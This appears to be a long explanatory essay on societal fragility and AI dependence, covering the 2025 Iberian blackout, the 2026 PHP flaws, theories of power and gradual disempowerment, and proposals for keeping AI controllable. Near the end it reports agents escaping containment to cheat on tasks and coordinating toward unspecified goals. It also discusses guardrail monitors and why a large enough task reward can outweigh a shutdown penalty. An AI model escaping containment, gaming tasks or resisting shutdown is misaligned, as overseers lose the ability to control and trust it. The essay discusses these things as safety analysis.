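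*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites eight reported deaths. It also estimates that 167 more people than usual died in Spain in the two days after the blackout (95% credible interval 28 to 300), particularly women aged 85 and over. The estimate comes from comparing all deaths that week with the number expected for the season and temperature. The paper finds no clear excess in Portugal. The interval is wide, so the true toll is very uncertain, but it was probably well above eight.

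### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how security researchers found some worrying bugs in the language in 2024. The bugs went unfixed because the researchers could not see how anyone would exploit them. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to turn them into a working attack that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without a password. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and for months the two worked privately with the largest hosting companies so that the companies could install fixes before the public release on 21 October.

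Details of PHP2Shell leaked early, according to *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026). Government bodies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the British government ordered the same for dozens of its sites. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive. Much of the visible disruption was therefore deliberate. The owners of these sites could limit access because their users could mostly wait, which would not have been true of people who needed a hospital's patient records.

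Accounts of the attacks conflict. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out. The security company Check Point told Tredger that the flaws had affected 10% of organisations worldwide. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass attacks in late October, and Whittaker, who had expected a wave of hacks, saw none at first. These accounts may be compatible if the higher figures include failed attempts.

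Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The lack of damage doesn't settle this, because the early fixes and precautions were meant to prevent damage. Whittaker credits the private distribution of fixes but also thinks people were lucky, because the bugs were hard to exploit.

Recovery was still incomplete weeks later. Organisations first had to find every copy of PHP they were running, including any inside products they had bought. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that reopened the same route for attackers. PHP has been dependable enough for most of the web to use it, but very few people are paid to maintain it. The PHP Foundation had just one full-time member of staff, according to a Reuters report that Whittaker cites.

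### Whether an internet crash could destroy society in a few days

In his 2015 essay on AI, Dennett wrote that people have become so dependent on the internet that if it crashed, "panic would set in and we could destroy society in a few days". He added that a crash could happen any day.

None of these three failures crashed the whole internet. The Iberian blackout came closest, because it left more than 50 million people without electricity, and many of them without telephone or internet service, for much of a day. *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (Woodward, 2026) describes panic in dimly lit supermarkets as people filled their trolleys. But public order held, and stocking up is fairly sensible when nobody knows how long an outage will last.

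Tonga and Puerto Rico both suffered badly during long outages, but neither society was destroyed. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 cut the undersea cable that connected Tonga to the internet, and the main island had only limited satellite links for about five weeks. Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's power grid in 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died in the six months after the storm, though the outage was only one of the reasons.

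Dennett could reply that both places had help from outside. Ships and aircraft brought supplies and engineers from unaffected countries, just as Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco. If the internet failed everywhere, rescuers would have the same problem as the people they were trying to help, so past disasters don't prove that a global crash would be survivable.

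His prediction of panic is less well supported. Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists spent decades interviewing disaster survivors and found that panic is rare and that people mostly help each other, often before officials arrive. On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats took roughly 500,000 people off Manhattan in about nine hours without a plan. During the Iberian blackout, Spain's ambulance services had no contingency plan for a power cut, but they worked closely with police, fire crews and utility companies, and moved many patients who relied on electrical equipment at home to places with backup power.

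People don't always cooperate in a disaster. When New York lost power for a night in July 1977, people looted more than a thousand shops, although the city's blackouts in 1965 and 2003 were mostly peaceful. The disasters that sociologists have studied were mostly local and fairly short, and people may be less willing to share food in the third week of a longer one, when they don't know whether more is coming.

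A long global failure of electricity and industry would do the most harm by reducing the food supply. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how far harvests would fall if both failed worldwide, for example after a massive solar storm or a cyberattack. It uses a statistical model of how maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and other inputs. In the first year, farmers could still use rationed stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal. Some regions in Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries, whose farmers use fewer industrial inputs, would lose much less.

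Those estimates describe yields per hectare, not how many people would have enough to eat. People could respond by planting more land or eating grain that now goes to livestock, which consume about a third of the world's crop calories. But a harvest is not much use to a city if nobody has the fuel to deliver it. The model also relies on differences between today's farms, which all operate in a world with industry, so its results for a world without industry are an extrapolation.

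An internet crash would not immediately cause a loss on that scale, because tractors would still run and power stations would still have fuel. It would lead to Moersdorf and colleagues' scenario only if it stopped power grids and factories for months. That is less likely because grid operators often have their own communication lines. But payments, deliveries and repairs all use the public internet, and they could fail in combinations that nobody has tested.

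Society would therefore probably not be destroyed within Dennett's "few days", though people would start to suffer in that time. People died on the first day of the Iberian blackout, and a city without deliveries could run short of food within a week or two. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish severe disruption from irreversible collapse, in which people permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation. Even if the harvest fell to half its normal size, and people starved, many would survive and could rebuild.

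### What AI adds

AI could make failures of this kind more likely by leading many organisations to rely on the same few suppliers. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by about 100 experts and backed by 30 countries, warned that if critical sectors come to rely on a small number of AI systems, a single bug could disrupt them all at once. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that banks that rely heavily on a few AI suppliers are vulnerable if they have few alternatives. The British parliament's Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the government had not yet placed any AI or cloud company under its new rules for suppliers critical to the financial system.

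These warnings describe what could happen without measuring how often it does. The Financial Stability Board acknowledged that regulators were still at an early stage of monitoring how banks use AI.

A backup supplier may share a weakness with the main one. In November 2025, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The outage disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

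AI can also fail while it seems to be working. If a thousand banks use their own staff to judge how risky a type of loan is, some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and many of the errors will cancel out. Suppose each judgment has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two banks' errors is ρ. The typical error of the average of n judgments is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

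If each bank's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 percentage points, the average across 1,000 independent banks is off by only about 0.3 points. If the banks consult similar AI models and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.25, the average is off by about 5 points, and adding more banks hardly helps. A better model reduces σ, but correlated errors could still lead the financial system as a whole to make a larger mistake than before, even though each bank makes smaller ones.

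There is some evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used test questions rather than loan decisions, but its results suggest that buying models from several suppliers gives less protection than it appears to.

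Releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, would work well against an AI model that crashes, because the first group of users would notice at once. Those users might not notice if a model made bad judgments only in unusual circumstances, just as CrowdStrike's tests missed a fault in a field they didn't check.

AI can also make societies less fragile, as the PHP episode illustrates. The bugs had been in the software for more than a decade. AI helped well-meaning researchers find a way to exploit them, and the largest hosting companies could install fixes before the public announcement. If criminals alone had found the exploit, there would have been no fix to install. AI can also help engineers diagnose faults and write repairs, which shortens outages.

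Attackers can use the same models, however, and Whittaker notes that some highly skilled attackers seem to have had a head start on the PHP flaws. Defenders also have more to do, because they have to find and update every server that has the flaw, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. So far, AI has more clearly speeded up the discovery of flaws than the search for affected servers, which often depends on whether an organisation knows what software it owns.

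Relying on AI for repairs would create a dependence like the one between the substations and the telephone exchanges. AI models run in data centres, which need electricity and communication networks. If engineers can no longer repair those networks without AI, they cannot fix a failure that takes the data centres offline. Spain and Portugal could restart their grids partly because some of their power plants can start without outside electricity. A society that uses AI to run its infrastructure would similarly need some engineers who can get the data centres working again without AI.

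## Whether machines without desires can hold power over people

The idea that people could end up serving machines that want nothing dates back to at least 1863. On 13 June that year, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to machinery. He wrote that the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals.

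Butler predicted that machines would succeed humanity as rulers of the earth, because people kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power". Yet his machines have none of the motives that people now fear in AI. They feel no ambition or greed, and enjoy "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". People fuel them, mend them and spend whole careers improving them. He expected the machines to treat people kindly in return, as people treat horses and dogs.

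Butler ends the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately. He writes that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

Butler was at least half joking. Christchurch City Libraries describes the letter as a satire, and the satire is obvious in its passage about "a fertile union between two steam engines". According to the preface of his novel *Erewhon*, the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, a country has followed the letter's advice and destroyed its more advanced machines.

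Butler's inference from dependence to power would also apply to wheat, which people in 1863 could not have done without either, but few would say that wheat held power over them. A stoker who shovelled coal into a steam engine was also obeying the owner who paid him, so Butler needed to explain what it would mean for the engine itself to hold power.

### Power as intention and power as position

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that "power may be defined as the production of intended effects", in *The Forms of Power*, a chapter of his 1938 book on the subject. A steam engine intends nothing, so by this definition it has no power over the stoker. If Andreessen is right that AI wants nothing, AI has none either. (An AI agent that tries one repair after another does intend effects in a thin sense, so Russell's definition might not exclude it.)

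Power can also come from occupying a position that people have to adapt to. Suppose most employers in a city use the same program to screen job applications. An applicant rewrites her CV to include the phrases the program looks for, and perhaps takes a course because the program gives credit for it. The program has changed what she does, though it has no opinion of her. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain advanced AI systems have become "de facto centers of power" in roughly this way, because they shape information and coordinate behaviour on a large scale.

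The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out how power can rest on dependence. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he proposed that A depends on B more when A cares more about something B can provide, and less when A can get it elsewhere. He then equated one side's power with the other side's dependence:

P(A over B) = D(B on A).

The applicant depends heavily on the screening program if she badly wants a job and every employer uses it. If half of them read applications by hand, she depends on it less. (This is looser than dependence in the strict sense, because the applicant need not have lost any skill or substitute.)

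Emerson's theory is about people and groups, however, and doesn't quite attribute power to the program. One side's power shows only when it demands something the other would rather refuse. The program makes no demands of its own, but the employers do, and the company that sells it to them might. Dependence on a machine therefore gives power first of all to whoever controls the machine.

Sometimes, though, nobody can use that control. An employer might dislike the program's criteria but receive 10,000 applications a week and have no staff left to read them. The seller might be unwilling to change criteria that all its customers have built their hiring around. Then everyone adapts to the program, including the people nominally in charge of it. Emerson came close to describing this when he wrote that two parties who depend heavily on each other might be "controlled by the relation itself".

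The toaster argument rules out power in Russell's sense only. It doesn't touch power that comes from position, which needs no mind.

This second sense of power would be too loose if it covered every constraint, since a town adapts to a river that floods but the river does not rule the town. The screening program is different because people made it and could have made it differently. The applicant can therefore reasonably ask who chose its criteria and who could change them. A machine is worrying when there is no good answer to the second question.

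### Autonomous technology and the people who choose it

Some twentieth-century thinkers believed this was already true of technology as a whole. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies decide almost everything by efficiency. When one method is measurably better than the rest, a manager who picks it has hardly made a choice, because anyone else in the job would have done the same. New methods also cause problems that only further methods can solve. Ellul concluded that technique, his word for the whole body of efficient methods, develops according to its own logic.

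The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and explained much of it without assuming that technology has a will. A large technology works only if its surroundings supply what it needs, so people who adopt it must rebuild them. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel stations and traffic police. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. Once most shoppers drive, developers build supermarkets on the edge of town, and people who never wanted a car need one to buy food.

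The usual objection is that people made all these decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also choose whether to invent a technology, and those who want to use it may pay somebody to invent it. On this view, if a town is miserable without a car, planners, voters and property developers made it that way.

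People can also stop using a technology after they have adopted it. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. The company disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. It's hard to describe a technology as out of control when one order can shut off its most advanced examples that quickly. But this was a comparatively easy case, since customers could presumably go back to older models.

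The metaphor also makes the choice sound freer than it often is. A haulage company can refuse to let AI plan its routes, but if its rivals accept and cut their prices, it will lose contracts until it adopts AI too or closes. Every company has a choice, yet the industry ends up where Ellul would have predicted. The drivers whose separate decisions led shops to stop selling maps were in much the same position.

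Governments can break this pattern by changing the rules for everyone at once, as they eventually did with leaded petrol. Autonomous technology is therefore a tendency that people can override if they act together. It would be much more worrying if the same pressures weakened their ability to do so.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could come to hold power over people without any system seeking power or disobeying anybody. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work, pay taxes and follow the rules. The influence people have through this need is easy to overlook, they say, because no society has ever been without it.

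The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%, so people do most of the producing and most of the buying. If AI did the work instead, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

The state is the most important case, because people would look to it to correct the other two. Kulveit and colleagues follow three things that a state now needs from its citizens:

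1. **Taxes.** A government that lives on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, the government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less to lose by neglecting everyone else. "Rentier states", which live mainly on oil money or something similar, already tend to be less answerable to their citizens.
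2. **Soldiers and police.** Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated weapons and surveillance don't refuse in this way. They could also help a government to stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.
3. **Law.** People write laws, interpret them and decide how strictly to apply them. If AI did most of this, the law could become so complicated that citizens needed an AI system to find out what it required of them.

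Governments would have good reasons to take each step. AI could make administration cheaper, and a country that relied on human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals. Rulers may also like AI officials that take no bribes and never build a following. The public might be pleased at first, since crime could fall and services could improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say. In the *absolute* form, the state no longer protects even their basic freedoms, because it loses nothing by ignoring them.

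A simple model with invented figures shows how the argument works. Suppose a government would gain g by ignoring the public on some question. Its revenue is R, of which a share h depends on people's work. If it ignores them, angry citizens strike, emigrate or evade taxes, and it loses a fraction c of that share. It also expects to lose v at the next election. It will listen to the public when

v + c × h × R > g.

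Let R be 100, c be 10%, v be 4 and g be 5. When people's work provides 80% of revenue, ignoring them costs the government 4 + 8 = 12, which is more than g, so it listens. If AI reduces that share to 20%, ignoring them costs 4 + 2 = 6, and the government still listens, but only just. If v then falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the government has become better at managing public opinion, the cost falls to 4, which is less than g, and it stops listening. It does so because it needs its citizens less, not because it has become more hostile to them.

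The example also shows that losing economic leverage doesn't matter if elections and courts are strong enough to keep v above g by themselves. Pensioners are some evidence that they can be. Most have stopped working, yet politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to upset them. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed many countries over time and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, though other researchers disagree.

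Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and its army. No existing country has a state that needs hardly anyone, which makes the theory difficult to refute but also leaves little evidence for its most extreme predictions.

Jedlička objects that the theory leaves out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides toward disaster "without meaningful opposition". People who expect to lose their jobs or influence tend to organise, and he thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. He seems right about how people will behave, but they might not win, and their chances are better while employers and armies still need them.

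Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and act together. They argue that using one institution to repair another often moves the problem into the first. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to support everyone. People have an income again, but it comes from a state that no longer relies on their taxes, so economic leverage shifts from the people to the government.

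The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits both sides of this dispute. It shows that people were still in charge of AI, but those people were a few officials and a company, and the customers had no say. Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens could lose their power over officials some time before officials lose control of the machines.

Handing over work does not by itself produce that future. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, a replacement they could turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They count disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic way of restoring people's influence remains. By that standard, nothing governments had delegated to AI by late 2026 comes close to permanent disempowerment.

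### Whether slow institutions offer protection

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI will transform society as quickly as many people in the industry expect. They think its capabilities will keep improving fast, but argue that the pace of social change depends more on how quickly people and organisations can change. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

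Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They call people who take only the potential seriously technological determinists, who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics. People who take only the obstacles seriously treat today's institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both seriously, a group they consider small.

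Part of their case rests on a "growing chasm" they see between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of government is also open-ended work, because no test can confirm that a housing policy is correct the way a computer can confirm a proof.

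If they are right, a state won't stop needing its officials in the next few years, and citizens have time to respond. The defence department's struggle to replace a single AI model supports their view, because the obstacles that delayed the replacement also slow adoption.

The speed of a change does not determine its direction. Kulveit and colleagues call their scenario gradual, and it could unfold over decades. Slow change gives people more time to object but also makes each step easier to accept. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat slowness as a safeguard in itself, since they say that institutions need serious reform and warn against defending the status quo for its own sake.

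It is also unclear whether AI adoption is slow where it matters most. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that AI spreads slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is "rapidly becoming integral" to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. If so, the obstacles are slowing the safeguards more than the technology.

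### Life under a kind superior

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would lose something even if AI never harmed them and always gave them what they wanted. He starts with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have responded by asking how to make powerful AI friendly. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, because even a kind owner has power over a pet.

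He relies on the republican theory of freedom. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, traces it to ancient Rome and the contrast between a citizen and a slave. A slave with an indulgent master may do as he pleases, but only because the master allows it. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does.

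On this theory, power is acceptable when the people under it can challenge it and stop it. Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. He replies that people could not stop such an AI from changing its mind and acting against them if it were as capable as its designers fear. A guarantee that it would never want to harm them would not make them free, because they would still depend on what it happened to want. They would be free only if it were unable to act against them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligent machine.

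Pettit also suggests a practical check for freedom, the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Sparrow expects that people living under a superintelligent AI would fail it, and would try to please the AI much as dogs try to please their owners.

All this assumes an AI with a will. Sparrow's machine might turn on people "if it wanted to", and a defender of the toaster argument can reply that it never will want to. Pettit's account partly supports this reply. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he writes that only another agent can dominate a person, and that the agent must be aware of its power to interfere. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, describes domination as interference "solely at the more powerful party's discretion". A power grid has no discretion, so it can't dominate anyone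 in this sense. Pettit also prefers the old word "independency" to "independence", because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency, which he doesn't think freedom requires. By his standard, a country isn't less free because it can't live without electricity.

Other philosophers think that a system can dominate people without being an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of warehouses where algorithms set the workloads. If a worker falls below the standard, the algorithm can cut her hours or dismiss her, and she usually has no way to contest it. Some writers on Karl Marx make a similar claim about markets. A factory owner who would like to pay more may be unable to because competitors who pay less would drive him out of business, even though no individual imposed this limit on him.

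Pettit's supporters reply that the company dominates the worker *through* the algorithm, which it installed and could change tomorrow. In the warehouse that seems correct, and it is also the more useful description, because the worker then knows whom to complain to. Calling the algorithm her boss would understate the company's responsibility, which is what Lanier feared about treating AI as a creature.

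The reply is weaker when nobody could bear the consequences of changing the system. Suppose every large employer uses such algorithms, and any company that drops them fails. The workers then have nobody in particular to blame, but they are no better able to contest their treatment than before. Their situation is not quite the one Sparrow describes, because they have no reason to flatter an algorithm that can't be pleased or offended and will never turn cruel on a whim. But they also can't persuade it to make an exception.

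Sparrow's conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to a machine with no will, though one of his reasons does. Like people under a kind master, people who depend on a machine that nobody can change without unacceptable consequences have no way to contest its decisions and make their objections count. Pettit would probably call this a misfortune rather than domination, but other people created it and might have prevented it.

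### What AI still needs from people

In his letter, Butler called the interests of machines and people "inseparable" because the machines of 1863 needed people to build, fuel and repair them. AI also needs people to build its data centres, run the power stations, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. This dependence might seem to prevent AI from gaining power over the people who keep it running.

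Emerson's theory gives two reasons to be cautious about taking comfort in mutual dependence. First, two sides that depend equally on each other can still have a great deal of power over each other. Second, in his account, a party depends on something only to the extent that it cares about it. A machine without desires doesn't care whether anyone repairs it, so people gain no leverage by threatening to stop the repairs. They can stop the machine but can't bargain with it, and if they stop it, they lose whatever they relied on it for. Mutual dependence is more reassuring when a machine has a survival drive, because it would then have a reason to keep its repairers content.

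When a machine has no desires, the work of maintaining it matters because it gives the workers leverage over other people. If the technicians who keep data centres running strike, the owners and the government have to listen. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode this influence.

Machines would be completely independent of people only if they could do every step needed to keep themselves running. They would have to mine and refine raw materials, make chips in some of the most complicated factories ever built, generate electricity, mend power lines after a storm and transport heavy equipment. They would also have to build and repair the robots that did all this. If a single essential step still needed people, the whole chain would depend on them.

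Without human help, some of the systems that machines depend on would fail sooner than others. If 10% of the working chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years. A power grid without operators or repair crews would probably fail much sooner.

By late 2026, robots could do only part of this work. They have welded car bodies and carried silicon wafers around chip factories for decades, but in places that engineers arranged to suit them. Repairs are harder to automate because faults differ and fixing one usually takes many steps. If a robot has a 95% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step repair only about 36% of the time. Harder repairs, such as mending a high-voltage line in the rain, would probably fail more often.

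Butler observed that machines already helped to make other machines, and that people had an interest in taking this further. Robots are now improving. A company that runs data centres would save money if robots could maintain them, so the industry has a commercial reason to end its machines' dependence on people.

Most people's leverage could also disappear long before the last step is automated. Suppose machines do nearly everything, but 50,000 engineers are still needed to run the chip factories. AI would depend on people as completely as ever, and those engineers could demand almost anything. Everyone else would have to hope that the engineers used their position on the public's behalf.

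## How to keep machines as tools and dependence reversible

People can guard against losing control of machines in two ways. They can build and regulate a machine so that it remains a tool and stops when told to, or they can stay able to manage without it. Neither is enough alone, because people who depend too heavily on a machine can't safely turn it off even if it obeys, and a good backup doesn't help much if the machine evades the order to stop.

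### Dennett's rules for makers and operators

Dennett wrote that "we're making tools, not colleagues" and wanted political and legal rules to defend the difference. He had in mind oracle-like machines that would have no fear of death and no feelings to hurt.

To get one of Dennett's operator licences, a person would have to pass an inverted Turing test. In the original test, a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. In Dennett's version, the judge is the one being tested, and she can't get a licence to operate a system until she can spot its weaknesses. Manufacturers would have to list the questions that a system can't responsibly answer, and would face heavy penalties for flaws they "overlook". Dennett also wanted people to condemn humanlike touches in software as false advertising. His example was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose simple tricks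 convinced people that they were having a serious conversation.

A rule against humanlike touches would also make some products easier to withdraw. Many of the users who fought to keep GPT-4o valued it as a companion, and they would have missed a plainer chatbot less. But it is hard to say which touches give a false impression, because a phrase like "I understand" may only be ordinary politeness.

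Licensing operators is more practical for specialist systems than for public chatbots. A hospital can train a few dozen people to run a diagnostic system, but nobody could examine everyone who asks a chatbot for medical advice. Governments license hundreds of millions of drivers, but cars work much the same way from year to year, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. An operator who had learned one model's weaknesses would soon have to learn another's.

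These rules also leave the danger, which Dennett himself stressed, that people could misuse even perfectly obedient machines. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 that machines "helpless by themselves" could still help one group of people control the rest.

### Tool AI and the pull toward agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. An agent, in his account, works out which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the result, with the likely consequences and some good alternatives, and the user decides. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. He thought even a very capable system could work this way.

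A driver can usually see when a suggested route is silly. But a plan to rebuild a bank's software might run to thousands of pages, and a manager who approves it without understanding it adds little human judgment.

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a more damaging objection in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would outcompete tools because they don't wait for a person at every step. He also expected agents to become more capable, because they can choose what to look at, try something and learn from the result, while a tool has only the data people give it.

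The products companies have released since then mostly support him. ChatGPT began in 2022 as a program that only wrote text, and four years later OpenAI was giving agents research tasks that take a person hours. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, which is a simple way of gathering its own data. Developers also train models on the results of such attempts. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example, still shows drivers a route, but Google's sister company Waymo now sells rides in cars that choose the route and drive it.

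Machines have remained tools where the prediction is the product. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, takes no action in the world, and two of its makers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Governments can also change the competition that Gwern described. If a law makes every company ask for approval before certain actions, no company loses business to a rival by asking.

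An agent can keep most of its speed even if a person must approve its most dangerous steps. Suppose a job takes 200 steps of five seconds each, or about 17 minutes without supervision. If a person spends a minute approving each step, the job takes more than three and a half hours. If she approves only the five steps that could do serious harm, it takes about 22 minutes, but she needs a reliable way to identify those steps.

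### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants that work done by a machine that doesn't pursue goals. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. He had proposed its main project, Scientist AI, earlier that year. Scientist AI centres on a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

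In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger of current models to "implicit agency", meaning goals that nobody specified. They think a model can pick up such goals by imitating people or by being rewarded in training for pleasing them. They propose a design meant to remove both sources.

To prevent imitation, a program would sort the training data into facts and things somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The data would record that the company made this statement on a certain date, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether the product is safe. A character's plea not to die would likewise be evidence about the character rather than text for the Predictor to imitate.

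Training would score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed body of data, never on the effects of its predictions. This is meant to keep it from learning to please or manipulate people, as a chatbot can learn to flatter people when it is rewarded for answers they like.

The Predictor could then act as a guardrail for an agent. If the agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the probability of harm with the patch, p₁, and without it, p₀. Ordinary software would block the patch if

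log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α,

where α is a threshold that people set. If the patch raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the left side is about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The same threshold would block an action that raised the probability from one in a million to two in a million, because the formula measures relative change. A strict threshold could therefore stop a great deal of nearly harmless work.

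Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions to allow a disaster, and nothing in its training would favor those errors. If a disaster required 20 such errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a gap in the data could cause all 20 errors at once. The proof doesn't cover that case, because it compares the Predictor with the best conclusions that can be drawn from its data, not with the truth.

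By July 2026, Scientist AI had a mathematical argument but no complete method for building it. Bengio and colleagues state what the data-sorting program must do but don't give an algorithm for it. Whether the Predictor could forecast well enough to supervise the most capable agents depends on further assumptions. The researchers also say that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent.

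Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents the system as a way to watch and block models that companies already run. Using it this way concedes a good deal to Gwern, since it means supervising agents on the assumption that companies will build them. Agents do need supervision. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio wrote in September 2026 that agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated toward goals that nobody specified.

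### Microsoft's rule that models accept shutdown

Microsoft has taken a more direct approach and drafted rules that bar its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It published the draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026. The code applies to the models that Microsoft develops in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft will guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*THE Journal*, September 2026).

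One reason to rank control above the task, instead of just penalising disobedience, is that a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards can make it always wrong to disobey a shutdown command. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000, the system still scores higher by disobeying to complete a task worth 1,001. Designers can avoid this by having the system compare its options on obedience first, and on the task only if they tie.

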